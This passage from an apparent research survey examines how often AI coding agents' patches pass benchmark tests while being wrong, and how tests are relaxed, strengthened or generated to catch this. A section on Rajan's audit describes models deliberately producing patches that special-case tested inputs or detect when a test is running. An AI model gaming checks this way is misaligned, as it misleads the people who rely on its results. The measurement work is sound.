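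Aggarwal and Hu describe such a case in pylint-4661. The issue is a request for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to stop storing its data in `~/.pylint.d` and follow a standard that puts such data under `~/.local/share`. The reference fix uses the cache directory instead, and the hidden test requires that location. None of the 30 best submissions passed. Aggarwal and Hu had a language model relax the test, but the reference fix still had to pass, so the new test had to allow more than the location named in the issue. It accepts almost any absolute path that contains the name pylint, except the old location and others directly in the home directory. All 30 submissions pass it, but so would a patch that stored the data in `/tmp/pylint`, which nothing in the issue supports. A test that accepted only the cache directory and the location named in the issue would have rejected that patch.

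To find out how often relaxing tests lets wrong patches pass, Aggarwal and Hu also had the model relax seemingly sound tests from 79 tasks that neither of their judges had flagged. They told it to remove the one requirement that a differently written fix would most likely miss. Of 417 patches that had failed the original tests, 120 (29%) then passed, 96 of them from five tasks. Aggarwal and Hu read a few patches from each of these five tasks. In four, the patches they read fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the removed requirement had covered.

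On the flagged tasks, 61% of 2,186 previously failed patches passed the relaxed tests. If all of these patches were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks out of 500. Aggarwal and Hu call these gains an upper bound because some of the patches may be wrong in ways the relaxed tests no longer check. Their safeguards required the relaxed tests to reject the original code and accept the reference fix and earlier passing patches, but did not include any patches known to be wrong.

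*Longtail-SWE* (2026) describes a narrower relaxation, for a task in which a program must accept a description in a text format called binary. The original tests also required the program to convert descriptions in an older format, charlist, to binary, as the reference fix does. Three patches by Claude Opus 5.5 failed because they accepted binary descriptions but did not convert charlist ones. All three pass the revised tests, which still require the program to preserve a binary description exactly.

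Tightening a test can make it reject valid patches, especially if someone derives the new assertions from the reference fix. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) therefore recommends checking both which invalid patches a strengthened test catches and which valid alternatives it still accepts.

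## Comparing passing patches with the developers' fix

Researchers can find wrong patches among those that pass by comparing them with the developers' fix. They can read the code side by side, or run both versions and look for differences in behavior.

### Reading patches by hand

In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) read patches from SWE-agent running on GPT-4, which led the SWE-bench leaderboard at the time. Its results file listed 286 of the 2,294 tasks as solved, a score of 12.47%. The test logs matched this listing for 251 of them. Three of the researchers independently compared each of the 251 patches with the reference fix, then settled disagreements by discussion.

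| Finding | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The issue or its comments contain the solution | 82 | 32.7% |
| The fix is incorrect | 32 | 12.7% |
| The fix is incomplete | 37 | 14.7% |
| The patch changes other files or functions than the reference fix | 9 | 3.6% |
| The fix is correct but different | 76 | 30.3% |
| The fix is correct and covers more than the reference fix | 15 | 6.0% |

Aleithan and colleagues blame weak tests for the incorrect fixes, the incomplete fixes and the changes in other places, which total 78 patches, or 31.1%. The leaked solutions are a separate problem, because a patch copied from the issue can be correct and so isn't evidence of a false positive.

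The study is best known for cutting the agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%. Leaked solutions account for 3.6 points of the 8.5-point drop, weak tests for 3.4, and the 35 patches without a confirming log for the remaining 1.5. The text also gives a corrected score of 5.49%, which still counts those 35 patches. On SWE-bench Verified, 25 of the agent's 112 passing patches (22.3%) were judged incorrect or incomplete.

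Reading is an unreliable way to tell whether two programs behave differently. Aleithan and colleagues' main example of an incorrect fix concerns a Django class for ordered sets, which has to support iteration in reverse. The reference fix reverses the dictionary that holds the class's items, while the agent's patch reverses the dictionary's keys. As described, the two patches should behave the same, because reversing a dictionary in Python yields its keys in reverse order. Aleithan and colleagues conclude that the outputs are entirely different, which they could have checked by running both patches.

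A patch that changes a different file from the developers' fix may still be correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* cites a study of 177 patches judged correct, 45 of which differed from the developers' code, some because they made the change in another place.

### How PatchDiff finds a difference

Wang and colleagues automated the search for differences with a program called PatchDiff. It uses differential testing, which runs two programs on the same inputs to find where their behavior differs. Given a passing patch and the reference fix, PatchDiff tries to generate a test that one passes and the other fails. It skips patches that differ from the reference fix only in comments.

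PatchDiff first decides which functions to test. It runs all the repository's test files on both patched versions and records the chain of calls from each test to a function the patch changed. The first function in the chain that lies outside the test files becomes a target function. It may be the changed function itself or one that calls it indirectly. Wang and colleagues chose functions that developers test directly because developers usually have specific expectations of how these should behave. PatchDiff keeps at most ten targets with the shortest chains, because a language model can more easily work out how a change affects a function a few calls away.

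For each target, PatchDiff collects the source files involved, removes functions outside the call chain, and marks the lines where existing tests call the target. It gives this code to GPT-4o mini, a small language model, along with both patches and an example call chain from each version. The model must reason about how the patches affect the target, then write a test file that distinguishes them. It makes ten attempts per target. If a test file doesn't distinguish the patches and some of its tests fail with both, the model can revise it up to twice to make those tests pass with the reference fix.

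Finally, PatchDiff discards tests that directly call functions other than the targets. It runs each remaining test 20 times on each version and keeps a test only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other. This removes most tests whose results vary by chance, although a test that failed in a single run would still be kept. For CodeStory's sympy patch, the surviving test tries to create a point with an imaginary coordinate.

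### How many of the differences are errors

Wang and colleagues studied 877 passing patches that three agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified. Before using PatchDiff, they ran every test file in each repository, not just the ones the pull request had changed. They ignored tests of coding conventions, such as one that checks for trailing spaces.

| Agent | Passing patches | Fail another developers' test | Differ according to PatchDiff |
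|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 (8.4%) | 91 (29.3%) |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 (7.6%) | 97 (32.2%) |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 (7.2%) | 72 (27.2%) |
| All three | 877 | 68 (7.8%) | 260 (29.6%) |

The 68 patches in the third column fail existing tests by the developers that the reference fix passes. Counting them as failures lowers the agents' scores by 4.5 points on average. But the developers' tests miss 215 of the 260 patches that PatchDiff found to differ from the reference fix, and PatchDiff misses 23 of the 68 that fail those tests.

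A patch that produces a different result may still be correct, so Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of 77 of the 260 differing patches (about 30%). One researcher judged each patch against the issue, the test results and the reference fix, and consulted a colleague about ambiguous cases. They judged 22 patches (28.6%) certainly wrong and 4 certainly correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

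In matplotlib-25311, one of the undecided cases, the plotting library crashes when a user saves a figure in Python's own storage format. CodeStory's patch leaves out the figure's canvas, the object on which matplotlib draws, and the canvas is still missing when the user loads the figure. With the reference fix, the canvas is available after loading, but the issue doesn't specify whether it should be.

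Of the 77 patches in the sample, 21 differed from the reference fix because they made an extra change, and only 4 because they left one out. Most of the others made a corresponding change in a different way or took an unrelated approach. Extra changes also caused 8 of the 22 errors that were certain.

If 28.6% of all 260 differing patches are wrong, that is about 74 patches. Adding the 23 that only the developers' tests caught gives about 97 wrong patches out of 877. On this basis, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of passing patches are wrong, and that this inflates the three agents' scores by an average of 6.4 percentage points, though their abstract gives 6.2.

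The sample is small, and with the 9.4-point margin that Wang and colleagues state for it, the 11.0% could be anywhere from about 8% to 14%. The 51 undecided patches matter more, because the same calculation would give about 31% if all of them were wrong. The estimate also counts a patch as correct if PatchDiff found no difference from the reference fix and no developers' test caught it. A stronger model than GPT-4o mini might have found more differences, so 11.0% is better read as a low estimate than as the middle of a range.

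### Asking a model for wrong patches

The agents in Wang and colleagues' study were trying to solve the issues. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, instead asked language models for patches that pass the tests without solving the issue, to learn how many tasks would reward such a patch if developers used them for training.

The main experiment covers 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, all from Django or the astronomy library astropy. The attacking model received the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, which were labelled as the solution it must not give. It proposed up to three patches per task, and the audit ran those in which the model expressed high confidence.

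Rajan then checked whether each passing patch behaved differently from the reference fix, because a model asked for a wrong patch may supply a correct one. The check first compared the changed lines. If they differed, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a script that called the changed code with 6 to 12 inputs and noted which inputs the issue described. The script ran twice with the reference fix, to exclude inputs with unstable results, and once with the patch. A task counted as vulnerable if at least one passing patch gave a different result from the reference fix.

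| Attacking model | Tasks with any difference | Tasks with a difference on an input from the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the reference fix, average of three runs | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 passed 14 tasks, but it passed three of them only with the reference fix itself. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 could see none of the reference fix, 31% of its passing patches were still the same fix. The shortest passing patch for a small bug is often the right one, but the model may also have remembered the published solution.

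Some of the patches that differed from the developers' fix returned the expected answer only for the inputs in the tests. Others repaired the code only if they detected that a test was running, and others fixed only part of the problem. Rajan read all 25 passing patches from Claude Sonnet 4 and found clear evasions on 8 of the 49 tasks, or 16.3%. No person read the differing patches from Claude Sonnet 5.5.

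These percentages are shares of tasks, so they don't estimate *a* or the share of passes that are wrong. They depend on how hard someone tries to find a gap in the tests. The stronger model more than doubled the rate on the same 49 tasks with the same tests, and it found 28 or 29 vulnerable tasks in each run but 35 across all three runs combined. Ordinary agents don't see the hidden tests and are usually trying to fix the bug.

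The same method revealed gaps in SWE-Bench Pro V2, even after the repair by Dan and colleagues. Rajan sampled 100 of its 642 tasks and gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 one attempt at each without the tests and one with them. Wrong patches passed on 23 tasks. A patch counted as wrong only if it failed an additional test that the reference fix passed. Another 35 tasks had a passing patch that the checks could not classify as right or wrong.

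In the audit's attacks on another benchmark, DeepSWE, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found a wrong patch that passed on 9 of 112 tasks (8.0%). Among ordinary attempts by five leading models on the public leaderboard, Rajan's procedure confirmed 12 of 1,344 passing patches as wrong (0.9%). The audit left out tasks that Rajan had already fixed or excluded, which may have removed some of the tasks with the loosest tests.

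That 0.9% also reflects a strict review. Of the 1,344 patches, 542 (40%) gave a different result from the reference solution on an input covered by the written instructions. Two language models agreed that 47 of these were wrong, and a further model review confirmed 12, classed 20 as harmless and left 15 undecided. Rajan notes that Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE attempts, which is close to Rajan's 40% before review, although they examined different attempts with different models. Much of the gap between 43.5% and 0.9% may therefore come from deciding which differences are errors rather than from finding differences.

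Rajan also tested whether ordinary agents do better on vulnerable tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had exploited 28 tasks in its first run. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench, agents passed these tasks 28.6 points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. But the gap was almost as large, 27.1 points, for the 32 tasks that the attacking model had passed with any patch, right or wrong. The first gap therefore mostly reflects that vulnerable tasks are easier to pass. After combining the three runs and controlling for this, Rajan found a remaining effect that chance would produce about 1.4% of the time, and calls it "real but modest". Only 4 of the 39 passable tasks were not vulnerable, so the comparison group was small.

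Checks for other kinds of work failed less often. Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 defeated the checks on 2 of 62 tasks in version 4.1. On an older version, 4 of 142 passing attempts by leaderboard agents were wrong. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which grades results such as fitted parameters, single attempts defeated the check on 1 of 67 tasks, and an agent with up to an hour per task defeated none of 61. Rajan then corrupted the reference results for 40 tasks in known ways, such as scaling them or adding noise, and ran the checks on them. Five checks accepted some of the corrupted results. The attacks had exploited none of these five, so a failed attack is weak evidence that a check is sound.

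### Wrong patches in training data

In addition to attacks, which show what tests would accept, Rajan examined patches that tests had already accepted in data used to train agents. The data came from SWE-smith, a collection of training tasks made by deliberately inserting bugs into working projects. Its developers published 5,016 records of agents at work, which they had used to train the model SWE-agent-LM-32B. They had kept each record because the agent's patch passed the tests.

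Rajan extracted 3,973 patches from these records and compared them with the reference fix, which reverses the inserted bug. Only 280 matched it. From the rest, the audit took one patch per task in 12 repositories and got a clear result for 873. Of these, 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the reference fix on some input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on a case that the issue describes.

Claude Opus 5.5 then judged these 169 patches against the issue. It called 60 wrong, which is 6.9% of the 873, and could not decide on 18. It called the other 91 harmless, for example because they returned the same items in a different order. Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same patches without seeing these verdicts. It agreed on 56 of the 60 but called another 32 wrong. The share of wrong patches is therefore 6.4% if both models have to agree and 10.5% if one is enough. One of the wrong patches removes a login service's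 security checks. No person labelled the cases, and since all the reviewers were Claude models, they may share some mistakes.

The denominator of the 6.9% figure leaves out patches that match the reference fix. Matches made up 7% of the extracted patches, so including them would lower the figure only slightly.

Two other training collections gave lower figures:

| Collection | Patches with a clear result | Judged wrong |
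|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 60 (6.9%) |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 26 (5.4%) |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | 9 (2.3%) |

The R2E-Gym patches come from the records used to train another model, R2EGym-32B. R2E-Gym's reference fixes are real changes by developers, and they often add a feature that could be built in many ways. So more of the patches differed from the reference fix only on inputs that the issue doesn't mention (59%, compared with 41% for SWE-smith).

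For Open-SWE-Traces, a collection published by NVIDIA, the standard for calling a patch wrong was stricter: two models had to flag it and a further review had to agree. If the eight patches flagged by only one model were also wrong, the share of wrong patches would be 4.4%, so the lower reported share is not good evidence that this collection is cleaner than the others. In two of the nine wrong cases, the tests covered only unrelated work that the developers had included in the same pull request, so a patch could pass without addressing the issue at all.

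### Tests that fail on the reference fix

The natural remedy for a wrong patch that passes is a test that rejects it. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write such tests for the SWE-bench tasks it had exploited, then ran them on the reference fix. Of the 105 tests with a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the reference fix. Six of these were examined more closely, and each contained a concrete mistake. One was written as if Django's `escape()` decodes HTML characters, when the function encodes them.

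A language model was a poor substitute for running the code to check whether a new test accepted the reference fix and rejected the wrong patch. Rajan could check 61 of the model's positive answers by running the code, and only 31 were right. In one experiment, the model judged 7 of 8 vulnerable tasks to be repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

A later version of the procedure, however, kept only tests that the reference fix passed and the wrong patch failed. A second search had by then raised the number of wrong patches found in the SWE-smith data to 324, and this version produced a working test for 290 of them.

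### Is the reference fix right?

PatchDiff and Rajan's audit both use the reference fix as the standard of correct behaviour. Wang and colleagues reason that a wrong patch must behave differently from the reference fix in some situation. That is true only if the reference fix is correct and complete.

OpenAI's screening for SWE-bench Verified mainly concerned the issue text and the tests, not whether the developers' fixes were right. Some researchers still treat developers' fixes as known to be correct. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) describes the reference fixes in SWE-bench Verified as "confirmed correct and self-contained". Dan and colleagues repaired hundreds of tasks in SWE-Bench Pro without changing any reference solutions.

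METR's review, in which maintainers accepted only 68% of the original fixes, comes closest to a direct check. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers rated the original fixes, on average, as about 90% of the way to being mergeable. METR attributes part of the 32% rejection rate to differences of taste over final details, so the rejected fixes are not necessarily faulty.

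Developers' fixes sometimes contain errors. *PatchGuru* (2026) describes a tool that infers what new code should do from the written description of the change. The tool found a previously unknown bug in a merged pull request, which handled addresses beginning with "file://" but not those beginning with "FILE://".

Security research provides more examples of faulty fixes, because an attack that still works is hard to dispute. *X.js* (2026) lists 94 published warnings about JavaScript packages where the demonstration attack still works on the version reported as fixed. Some of these warnings may name the wrong version, but for two packages the attack also worked on the latest release. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) studies vulnerabilities that needed more than one patch. In one case, the first patch added a check on device names that rejected most valid names and created a new way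 to disable the system. Neither study covers the projects in SWE-bench, and both focus on failures, so they can't show how often SWE-bench's reference fixes are faulty.

A faulty or incomplete reference fix can make a good patch look wrong. The sympy task with the empty tuple is one example, and the SWE-smith data contain others. In 15 of the 91 differences judged harmless, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference fix did. Someone who reads the issue can catch such false alarms, as Wang and colleagues did when they classed some differing patches as correct. *P2Patch* (2026), which evaluates repairs of security holes, avoids the problem by separately listing attacks that still work after the official fix. A patch that blocks one of these attacks may be better than the official fix in that respect.

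Comparing a patch with the reference fix doesn't reveal an error if both mishandle the same input in the same way. PatchDiff can even hide such an error. When a generated test fails with both the patch and the reference fix, the language model revises the test to pass with the reference fix, which may replace a correct expected result with a wrong one.

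## Adding tests that wrong patches fail

When someone finds a wrong patch that passes the test suite, they can add a test that the patch fails. The new test applies to every later agent, so nobody has to find the same mistake by hand again. Researchers call this test augmentation.

The forerunner is EvalPlus, which Jiawei Liu and colleagues published in 2023 for benchmarks in which a model writes a single short function. EvalPlus made new test inputs by altering existing ones, for example by removing or repeating an item in a list. According to Li and colleagues, the new tests lowered pass rates on two popular benchmarks by 15–20%.

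Whole projects are harder to test this way. A test may have to import several modules and set up objects before it can call the code it checks, and a test generator must first identify which of the project's files to test.

### Where a new test belongs

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to choose where to add tests and then write them. The model first picked the three files most likely to need new tests, based on the issue, the original tests and a tree of the project's files. It then picked the relevant functions and classes in those files from their headers alone, and finally read their code to choose the lines. Given those lines and ten lines of context on either side, it wrote new test cases and the imports they needed. It wrote 61 versions per task, nearly all at settings that make a model's output more varied.

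UTBoost runs these tests on the reference fix and on agents' patches that passed the original tests. If the results differ, UTBoost flags the task as suspect. Two of the researchers, each with four years of software testing experience, then read the tests and patches, and both had to agree that the original tests had a gap.

One confirmed gap is in a test for seaborn, a Python library for statistical charts. To resolve the issue, an agent must make a curve-fitting function handle missing data in its two inputs, x and y. The original test has missing values in both. A patch by an IBM agent removes the missing values from each input separately and raises an error if the two end up with different lengths. The patch passes the original test but fails when only x has missing values.

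Yu, Zhu and colleagues confirmed gaps in 36 tasks. Of these, 23 belong to SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks, and 26 to SWE-bench Verified; some are in both. On the Lite tasks, the new tests rejected 170 of 599 passing patches (28.4%), and on the Verified tasks 92 of 584 (15.7%). Both percentages cover only patches for tasks with a confirmed gap.

UTBoost also found a fault in the program that reads the test log. SWE-bench extracts test names by matching text patterns, which fail when an entry runs over several lines. For one test in django-13710, the program recorded "Regression for #9362", part of a description, as the test's name. Such errors had corrupted the lists of required tests for 54% of the tasks in both subsets. When Yu, Zhu and colleagues corrected the program and the lists, 64 patches on Lite and 79 on Verified changed from pass to fail. Better tests would not have removed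 these false positives, because they came from miscounted results.

The new tests and the corrected program rejected 345 patches that had previously passed, 176 on Lite and 169 on Verified. On the Verified leaderboard of December 2024, Amazon's agent lost seven passes and the second-placed agent, devlo, lost three, which left them tied for first place at 53.6%. The rankings of 18 of 44 agents on Lite and 11 of 45 on Verified changed. The changes in score were small, around one point for most of the leading agents on Verified.

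UTBoost needs a passing patch to compare with the reference fix, so it can't examine a task that no agent has passed. It also detects a gap in the tests only if an agent's wrong patch has already passed because of that gap.

### Breaking the reference fix on purpose

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) add tests without needing an agent to make the mistake first. Their method has two stages, and they used GPT-5 for both.

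In the first stage, the model reads the issue, the reference fix and the original tests, and writes new tests. It then loosens any that require incidental details of the reference fix, such as the wording of an error message. Next, program slicing identifies the code relevant to the fix by tracing data and control flow from the changed lines, back to the lines that affect them and forward to the lines they affect, within the same function or class. If the tests never run some of these lines, the model writes tests that do.

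A test can run a line and still accept whatever the line returns, as the test for Django's `Paginator` did. In the second stage, the model therefore writes deliberately wrong variants of the reference fix that still pass the original tests. Three language models vote on whether each variant concerns the issue and whether it behaves differently from the reference fix. If a wrong variant also passes the tests from the first stage, the model writes a test that the variant fails. If a variant that behaves like the reference fix fails a test, that test is too strict and the model loosens it.

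In django-10973, Django has to give PostgreSQL's command-line program a database password through an environment variable. Python accepts only text for such variables, so the reference fix converts the password to text. The original test uses the password "secret", which is text. Twenty-five passing patches leave out the conversion and fail a new test that supplies other types, such as a number. These patches are wrong if judged against the reference fix, but arguably not if judged against the issue, which, as Yu, Cao and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention passwords that aren't text.

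Yu, Cao and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 best agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. Of these, 2,184 (19.78%) failed, across 251 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and the agents' scores fell by an average of 14.6 points. The leading agent, Trae with ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Code model, dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. Live-SWE-agent, previously second, moved into first with 65.4%.

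All 30 agents changed rank, but this count is a poor measure of how much the order changed. When Yu, Cao and colleagues ran UTBoost's tests on the same patches, the tests rejected only 105 and lowered scores by 0.7 points on average, yet 24 agents changed rank because their scores were so close. The correlation between the old and new rankings, where 1 means an unchanged order, is a better measure. It was 0.98 with UTBoost's tests and 0.82 with the new ones.

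Most of the effect came from GPT-5's first batch of tests, which rejected patches on 190 tasks before any slicing. Tests for uncovered lines raised this to 198, and the wrong variants raised it to 251. The result doesn't seem to depend on GPT-5. On a sample of 50 tasks, tests written by the open model GLM-4.7 rejected patches on 31 tasks, the same number as GPT-5's tests, though they lowered scores somewhat less.

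Yu, Cao and colleagues also applied the method to 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, before its repair, and rejected at least one passing patch on 97 of them (64.7%). The rate on SWE-bench Verified was 50.2%, and they conclude that harder tasks don't necessarily have stronger tests. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SWE-Bench Pro, because its 150 tasks were all ones that at least one agent had passed, while the figure for SWE-bench Verified covers all 500 tasks. But the average drop in scores was also slightly larger on SWE-Bench Pro, at 16.5 points.

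In *Probe to Generate*, Li and colleagues use wrong variants in much the same way. They made some with a language model and others with fixed edits, such as swapping "and" for "or". On 77% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, at least one variant passed the original tests. They kept a new test only if the reference fix passed it, at least one of these variants failed it, and it gave the same result when they rewrote the code without changing its behaviour. This left 1,014 tests on 211 tasks, which reduced the scores of the ten best agents by 4.2% to 9.0%. The tests from *SWE-ABS* lowered the scores of the five best agents by 12 to 17 points. Stricter rules for keeping tests may explain part of the difference, but the two studies also generated their tests differently.

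### Tests written for a single attempt

A suite that someone strengthens in advance can still miss mistakes that nobody anticipated. TestJack, the system that Yao and colleagues built, instead writes new tests for each passing attempt after reading it. They describe a task by three nested sets of behaviour:

tested behaviour ⊆ required behaviour ⊆ reference behaviour

Tested behaviour is what the hidden tests check. Required behaviour is what the task text asks for, explicitly or implicitly. Reference behaviour is everything the reference fix does, including choices that the text leaves open. False positives arise when the tests don't check some required behaviour, because a patch can then pass without it.

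The nesting shows why neither the text nor the reference fix is enough on its own. A test based only on the reference fix may enforce one of its arbitrary choices. A test based only on the text may expect the wrong result, and nothing would reveal the mistake. Yao and colleagues therefore search for a witness test, which has to meet three conditions:

- it checks something the task requires;
- the reference fix passes it;
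- the attempt fails it.

To check an attempt, an agent running GPT-5.5 divides the task text into requirements and notes which of them the hidden tests check. It looks for code in the attempt that the tests never run and for signs of cheating, such as special treatment of the tested inputs. Then it writes tests for the problems it suspects. A second agent decides whether the task text justifies each test, under instructions not to infer requirements from the reference fix. The attempt is refuted if it fails even one accepted test.

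In a SWE-Bench Pro task from the music server Navidrome, the program has to record each album's image files. The task description explicitly requires a new database column for their paths. The only graded test checks whether a scan of a folder finds the file `cover.jpg`. An attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol scans the folder correctly but never creates the column, so the program can't store what it finds. The witness test sets up a temporary database and checks for the column. Some of Navidrome's older tests also fail on this attempt, but the benchmark doesn't run them.

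The nesting that Yao and colleagues assume does not hold for some of the tasks described earlier. The scikit-learn test that requires one exact warning goes beyond what the issue specifies. In the sympy task, the reference fix mishandles empty tuples, so TestJack would discard a correct test that the fix fails.

Requirements that the text only implies are harder to judge, so Yao and colleagues check how many of the models that passed a task skip them. If most of these models skip a requirement, the researchers blame the text and don't count the omission against an attempt. If at most half skip it, they count the omission as an error. Yao and colleagues concede that models may also skip a requirement they have understood, for example because training on test results never rewarded meeting it.

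TestJack was applied to 4,487 passing attempts by Claude, GPT and Gemini models on five benchmarks. The first three benchmarks in the table have tests that their developers wrote from scratch, partly to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from pull requests.

| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Refuted | Success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 (43.5%) | 45.7% → 25.8% |
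| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 (18.2%) | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 (53.6%) | 35.4% → 16.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 (7.6%) | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 219 (29.2%) | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| All five | 4,487 | 1,545 (34.4%) | 50.6% → 33.2% |

The overall refutation rate of 34.4% mostly reflects one benchmark, DeepSWE, which accounts for 63% of the passing attempts and 80% of the refuted ones. Without DeepSWE, 18.6% of passing attempts were refuted.

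Fully auditing every attempt is expensive, and attempts at the same task often share a mistake, so Yao and colleagues also tried a cheaper variant on DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon. An agent writes tests for unchecked requirements before seeing any attempt. TestJack then audits up to three randomly chosen attempts per task and runs each accepted test on all the other attempts. This cost about $4,000, 85% less than the full audit, and found 72.4% of the attempts that the full audit had refuted.

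However, the full audit had refuted only 49.2% of the 1,863 attempts that the cheaper variant refuted. Yao and colleagues mainly blame unclear instructions, which matter more when one test is used to judge many attempts. One DeepSWE task adds a flag called `is_following_end` to a scrolling text window without defining what it means while automatic scrolling is off. All 30 attempts they audited follow one sensible reading and the reference fix follows the other, so all 30 fail a test of the flag.

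### How many added tests are wrong

When an added test rejects a patch that passed the original tests, the test may be wrong. *SWE-ABS*, *Probe to Generate* and TestJack all discard any test that the reference fix fails. This check is useful, since 61.9% of the repair tests in Rajan's experiment failed it. But it only shows that a test accepts one correct patch, and the test may still reject others.

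Yu, Zhu and colleagues dealt with this by reading the tests and patches themselves. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected their added tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks (10.6%) with tests that enforced details of the reference fix. After they corrected these tests, 2,184 patches were rejected, or 19.8% of the passing patches. Without those 53 tasks, the total is 1,683, or 15.2%.

The 10.6% that Yu, Cao and colleagues call a false-negative rate is a share of tasks and describes the tests before correction. It doesn't show how many of the 2,184 rejected patches are correct. The team also analysed 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic, 35 to incomplete fixes and the rest to smaller categories of error. Since each patch was assigned an error, they may all have been wrong, but the stated purpose was to sort the errors, not to look for correct patches.

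Yao and colleagues independently checked the method from *SWE-ABS* on other benchmarks, using it to generate tests for DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon. The tests rejected 248 passing attempts, and TestJack's full audit agreed with 50.4% of those rejections. Yao and colleagues suggest that many of the other attempts were rejected for choices that the instructions leave open, such as the exact text of an error message. TestJack, whose verdicts are fully automatic, may also have missed some real errors. Both the search for errors and the review of the tests rely on a language model, so the reviewer can repeat a misreading of the task text.

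Zhang and colleagues set a stricter condition when they strengthened the tests of SWE-Gym. They turned the scripts that had exposed false positives into new tests, but kept a test only if the reference fix and every other passing patch not labelled a false positive passed it. This left 493 tests on 143 tasks. The condition keeps the new tests from rejecting alternative fixes that an agent actually wrote, whereas the variants in *SWE-ABS* all derive from the reference fix. It also removes some good tests, because the patches that Zhang and colleagues could not classify probably include wrong ones.

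Added tests can be unreliable even for simple programming problems. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines all 2,821 programs in one set that passed the original tests but failed extra ones. Only 47.57% were confirmed to be wrong. The others failed for reasons such as extra tests that reject correct code, invalid test inputs, mismatched conventions and limits on computing resources. The first version of the classification put the share of wrong programs at 68.84%, and later revisions of the rules lowered it.

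Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPATCHTEST*, measured whether tests written by coding agents accept incorrect patches or reject correct ones. They gave agents 619 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, DeepSWE and a multilingual version of SWE-bench. For each task, they had collected an average of 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches from many agents. A set of tests succeeded only if it failed on the original code, passed with the reference fix, accepted every correct patch and rejected every incorrect one. The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote such tests for 9.21% of the tasks.

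Its tests were mostly too strict. They rejected 88.6% of the incorrect patches but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. For a task from Caddy, a web server, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a test that requires an error message when a certain setting is empty. The test rejects a correct patch for lacking this message, which neither the issue nor the official tests require.

Checking the tests against the reference fix would not have solved the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests failed on the original code and passed with the reference fix on 59.29% of the tasks. Among those tasks, the tests gave the right result for every patch in about 16%.

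Two features of the experiment make the 9.21% result look worse. A single mistake among more than a hundred patches fails the whole task, and Lu and colleagues had removed the tasks that the agents found easiest to write tests for. Some labels may also be wrong, because a patch counts as "correct" if it passes the official tests. If the official tests accept a wrong patch, the scoring penalizes an agent's test for rejecting it. Lu and colleagues excluded tasks with visibly weak tests, but this may not have removed all such cases. On DeepSWE, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests accepted only 34.3% of the patches labeled correct. If TestJack is right about that benchmark, many of the rejections were correct.

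### Why the measured shares run from 1% to 34%

The table lists the main measurements of the wrong share of passes, including those from earlier sections.

| Study | Wrong share of passes | Passing work examined | What counts as wrong | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajan | 0.9% (12 of 1,344) | DeepSWE, five leading models | Violates the written instructions | Language models, in several reviews |
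| Yu, Cao and colleagues, using UTBoost's tests | 1.0% (105 of 11,041) | SWE-bench Verified, 30 best agents | Fails an added test | Tests by GPT-4o |
| Rajan | 6.9% (60 of 873) | SWE-smith training records | Wrong on a case the issue describes | Language model |
| Yao and colleagues | 7.6% (61 of 805) | SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Sol | Fails a witness test | Agents running GPT-5.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | 11.0% (estimate for 877) | SWE-bench Verified, three agents | Certainly wrong by the issue, or fails another developers' test | Researchers, on a sample |
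| Yu, Cao and colleagues | 15.2% or 19.8% (of 11,041) | SWE-bench Verified, 30 best agents | Fails an added test | Tests by GPT-5, which researchers inspected |
| Zhang and colleagues | 26.1% (of 1,854) | SWE-Gym, a small model | Breaks existing behaviour | Two language models and a script |
| Aleithan and colleagues | 31.1% (78 of 251) | SWE-bench, SWE-agent with GPT-4 | Incorrect, incomplete or in a different place | Three researchers reading code |
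| Yao and colleagues | 34.4% (1,545 of 4,487) | Five benchmarks, leading models | Fails a witness test | Agents running GPT-5.5 |

Much of the spread comes from the method used to look for errors. On the same 11,041 patches, the tests from *SWE-ABS* rejected about 20 times as many as UTBoost's tests did, so differences between agents can't be the reason. Yao and colleagues also compared methods on 2,931 passing attempts from three benchmarks. Tests generated with the method from *SWE-ABS* rejected 8.5% of these attempts, TestJack's full audit rejected 43.2%, and its cheaper variant rejected 63.6%.

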